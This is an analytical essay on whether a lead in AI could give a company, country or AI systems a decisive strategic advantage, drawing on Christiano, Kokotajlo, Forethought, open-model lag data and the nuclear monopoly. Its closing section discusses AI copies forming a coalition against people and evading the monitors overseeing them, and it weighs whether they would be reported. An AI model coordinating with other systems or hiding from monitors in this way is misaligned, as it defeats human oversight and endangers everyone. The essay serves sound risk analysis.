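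Adding AI workers doesn't increase output in proportion, either. If output depends equally on thinking and on physical things such as machines and materials, 16 times as much thinking multiplies output by only four. If each machine already has all the instructions it can use, more thinking adds nothing until someone builds more machines or finds a better design.

Paul Christiano argued in a contribution to Grace's summary that a small group with a new technology usually loses its lead because the rest of the world is so much larger. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, still a modest share of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

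A reader replied that the team would need to control only key parts of the economy, such as the armies, and could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano thought it more likely that others would take a dominant company's assets by force. A larger company would also need a smaller multiple. One that spends $50 billion a year would reach $10 trillion with a 200-fold gain. But it would have to turn its research skill into that much useful output before anyone stopped it, which requires much more than having the best model.

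### Can a slow takeoff give someone a decisive lead?

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that Bostrom's first step isn't necessary. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. He claimed that at several points in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, a single modern warship could have defeated an entire fleet of the older type.

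If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead would be enough at 10 times the pace, and a lead of less than four months at 100 times. Leads of that length are common in technology. Britain failed to keep its early industrial inventions secret because it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company would have to guard one organization for a few years. Kokotajlo concluded that even a slow takeoff had at least a 30% chance of producing a decisive advantage.

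He later found a serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of secret ideas a leader has with the time others need to catch up. Suppose every developer gains 10 ideas a year, mostly from public research, and the leader is three years ahead because it has 30 ideas that nobody else knows. If public research then speeds up and everyone gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300.

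The argument still fails if the lead is measured in ideas instead of years. A thirty-year lead, which used to be decisive, was 300 ideas at the old pace, so the leader would still be 270 ideas short. In Kokotajlo's comparison, two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks.

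Progress shared by all competitors matters less if the leader does most of the research itself. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. An intelligence explosion inside one company could give it that large a share, because its own AI systems would supply most of the new ideas and the company could keep them secret. His corrected argument therefore depends on roughly the kind of feedback that the original was meant to work without.

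Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take control through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also dominate without a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) supposes that AI and robots can do all work, so a country can use its output to make more workers. Growth might then become super-exponential, although most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

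On such a path, the larger economy grows faster, and its share of world output keeps rising. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, and each bloc's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own output. If the larger bloc reaches a singularity after 30 years, its share is 67% after 15 years, 86% after 27 years and 98% about four months before the singularity. If both blocs instead grew exponentially at the same rate, their shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

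A country with less than half of world output can't win in this way if all the other countries trade with one another, because they form the larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Forethought calculates that if the US position improved as much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, its share would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

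A bloc that cut off trade would first have to replace what it used to import. No country makes advanced chips alone, and the machines that print them come from one Dutch company, ASML. Even if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, a bloc with more than half of world output would keep its share, and Forethought thinks a government might accept the loss if its economy was about to double every few weeks. That is optimistic, because it assumes the bloc could grow that fast without the machines it used to import.

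Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' labour abroad. In its example, American AI instructs workers in Germany to build robots in German factories. Those robots then build more robots there, where others can take them apart and copy them. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

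In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research, because no human would know them. The commenter adds that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. Such secrecy seems plausible for training methods, but much less so for a robot that customers can buy. The exceptions are also large, since other countries would have strong reasons to attack or impose an embargo.

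Forethought thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the rest of the world, but probably wouldn't. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth, and the company's monopoly on the best AI lasts nine more months. If the company's machines and factories double every month, it will have $512 trillion worth when the monopoly ends. If they double every year, it will have only $1.7 trillion worth. Forethought originally estimated yearly doublings for the period soon after human-level AI, but later judged faster doublings more plausible if the company has already gone through a software intelligence explosion.

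A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest would be very hard to overtake.

### How quickly do others catch up?

The best measurements of imitation in AI come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These measurements show how long a developer's lead lasts before everyone has access to a similar ability.

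| Measurement | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, earlier models on cybersecurity tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, the model GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The four-month lag is Epoch AI's average since January 2026, and Epoch AI also reports a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had grown slightly, since Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of about 7 points. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag was shrinking in cybersecurity. Neither finding shows a leader pulling far ahead of its imitators, at least among public models.

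The lag can make the leader look closer than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) distinguishes the age of the closed model that an open model has matched from the open model's distance to the best model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had scored 60. On the ECI, the 8-point gap would take almost seven months to close at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

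These comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models. If a leader keeps its best systems for internal research, the true gap may be several months longer. Withholding them might also slow imitation, because followers learn from published results and from the answers of models they can use. Even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, which included a chart of how performance rose with computation, made the method easier to reproduce. A company that expected a decisive advantage might stop selling access to its models and publishing its results, but it would then lose revenue it needs for chips.

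But the leader's nearest rivals are usually other companies with closed models. In September 2026, the top two models on the ECI were two points apart, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. Such a rival could close the gap at once if it stole the leader's model and had enough chips to run it. One reader of Grace's summary made this objection to Bostrom, who thought a rival might need months to change its approach. Differences in hardware might slow the rival down, and it might be slow to admit that its own method was worse, but neither delay seems likely to last months if the explosion is obvious.

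### The American nuclear monopoly

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. It compares this lead to the start of the atomic age. But the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet made at that time, and it did not come to rule the world.

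The United States tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. The lead lasted just over four years, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project.

Some people think the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. In the discussion of Grace's summary, one reader suggests that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities and kept building bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The United States had few bombs at first, each with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, and its bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences. Losing several cities might have led Stalin to occupy the rest of Europe instead of surrendering.

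Nobody can test either version, but the US nuclear monopoly shows that a country with a huge lead in one technology can fail to dominate when its weapons are scarce, its rival can absorb losses, and it is unwilling to attack. Grace adds that a small group within the United States would have found it hard to dominate the world even if the country as a whole had done so. AI differs from nuclear weapons in that software is quick to copy, and a general system could help with intelligence, production and diplomacy as well as bombs. The copies would still need chips and electricity, and the system would need weapons or people to act on its plans.

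Existing nuclear weapons make it harder for the leader in AI to gain a decisive advantage. In an interview with two researchers, Luisa Rodriguez discusses a country that uses AI to develop a first strike that would destroy 95% of a rival's warheads. If the rival had 200, ten would survive. The attacker couldn't rehearse the strike against its real target, so it couldn't be sure of destroying even 95%. Command bunkers 700 metres underground would survive, but the networks that connect them to the weapons might not, so a cyberattack is the more plausible way to prevent retaliation.

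Faster research could eventually weaken these defences. Submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find, and tenfold faster progress in undersea sensing would bring a century's worth of advances in a decade. But rivals could hack or bomb the leader's data centres before then, while the leader was still vulnerable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict. Retaliation and sabotage give a nuclear-armed state good protection against a leader that advances slowly. They would help much less if the intelligence explosion went unnoticed or if the leader could secretly disable the state's nuclear weapons.

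### When the advantage belongs to the AI systems

Grace points out that AI systems could together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies. This protects us only while the copies do what those people want. If the copies acted together for their own aims, close competition between companies would not protect us, because AI systems would have the advantage over people.

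A decisive advantage could arise without a runaway explosion. Suppose AI improves at a steady exponential rate, and for ten years companies and governments give it more and more of their work because each new use saves money. AI systems come to write most software, run supply chains, advise officials and operate weapons. Together they could control more than people could take back, even if no single system were superintelligent. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes the danger as a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to form a coalition against the existing order.

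People who think a lead in AI could become decisive often cite the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, in which Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men of their own. Local allies and imported diseases were major causes of both victories. Kokotajlo thinks the allies strengthen the comparison, because AI systems could also take sides in human conflicts, perhaps as advisers to one faction, and end up in charge. The point about allies is fair, but AI has no obvious counterpart to smallpox, and the empires had never met such an enemy.

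The best objection is that the copies might not cooperate. Systems from different companies could have different aims, and even copies of one model get different instructions and information. Each would need to confirm that the others were ready without alerting the people or AI systems monitoring them. If a plot involved 1,000 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000.

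But copies of one model are not independent. If they all make the same choice, and there is a 1% chance that the choice is to report the plot, the plot stays secret 99% of the time. Monitoring is therefore much more useful if the monitors come from different developers or have different training, and if researchers have checked that they don't make the same mistakes. Nobody knows how similar the choices of future systems would be in a situation new to all of them.

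AI systems would also depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips until robots could do that work. A group of AI systems that turned against everyone too early might shut itself down. This dependence makes a complete takeover much harder than gaining control of computers, but it is weaker protection against other disasters. A system that could destroy much of civilization, and itself with it, would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it could not rule afterwards.
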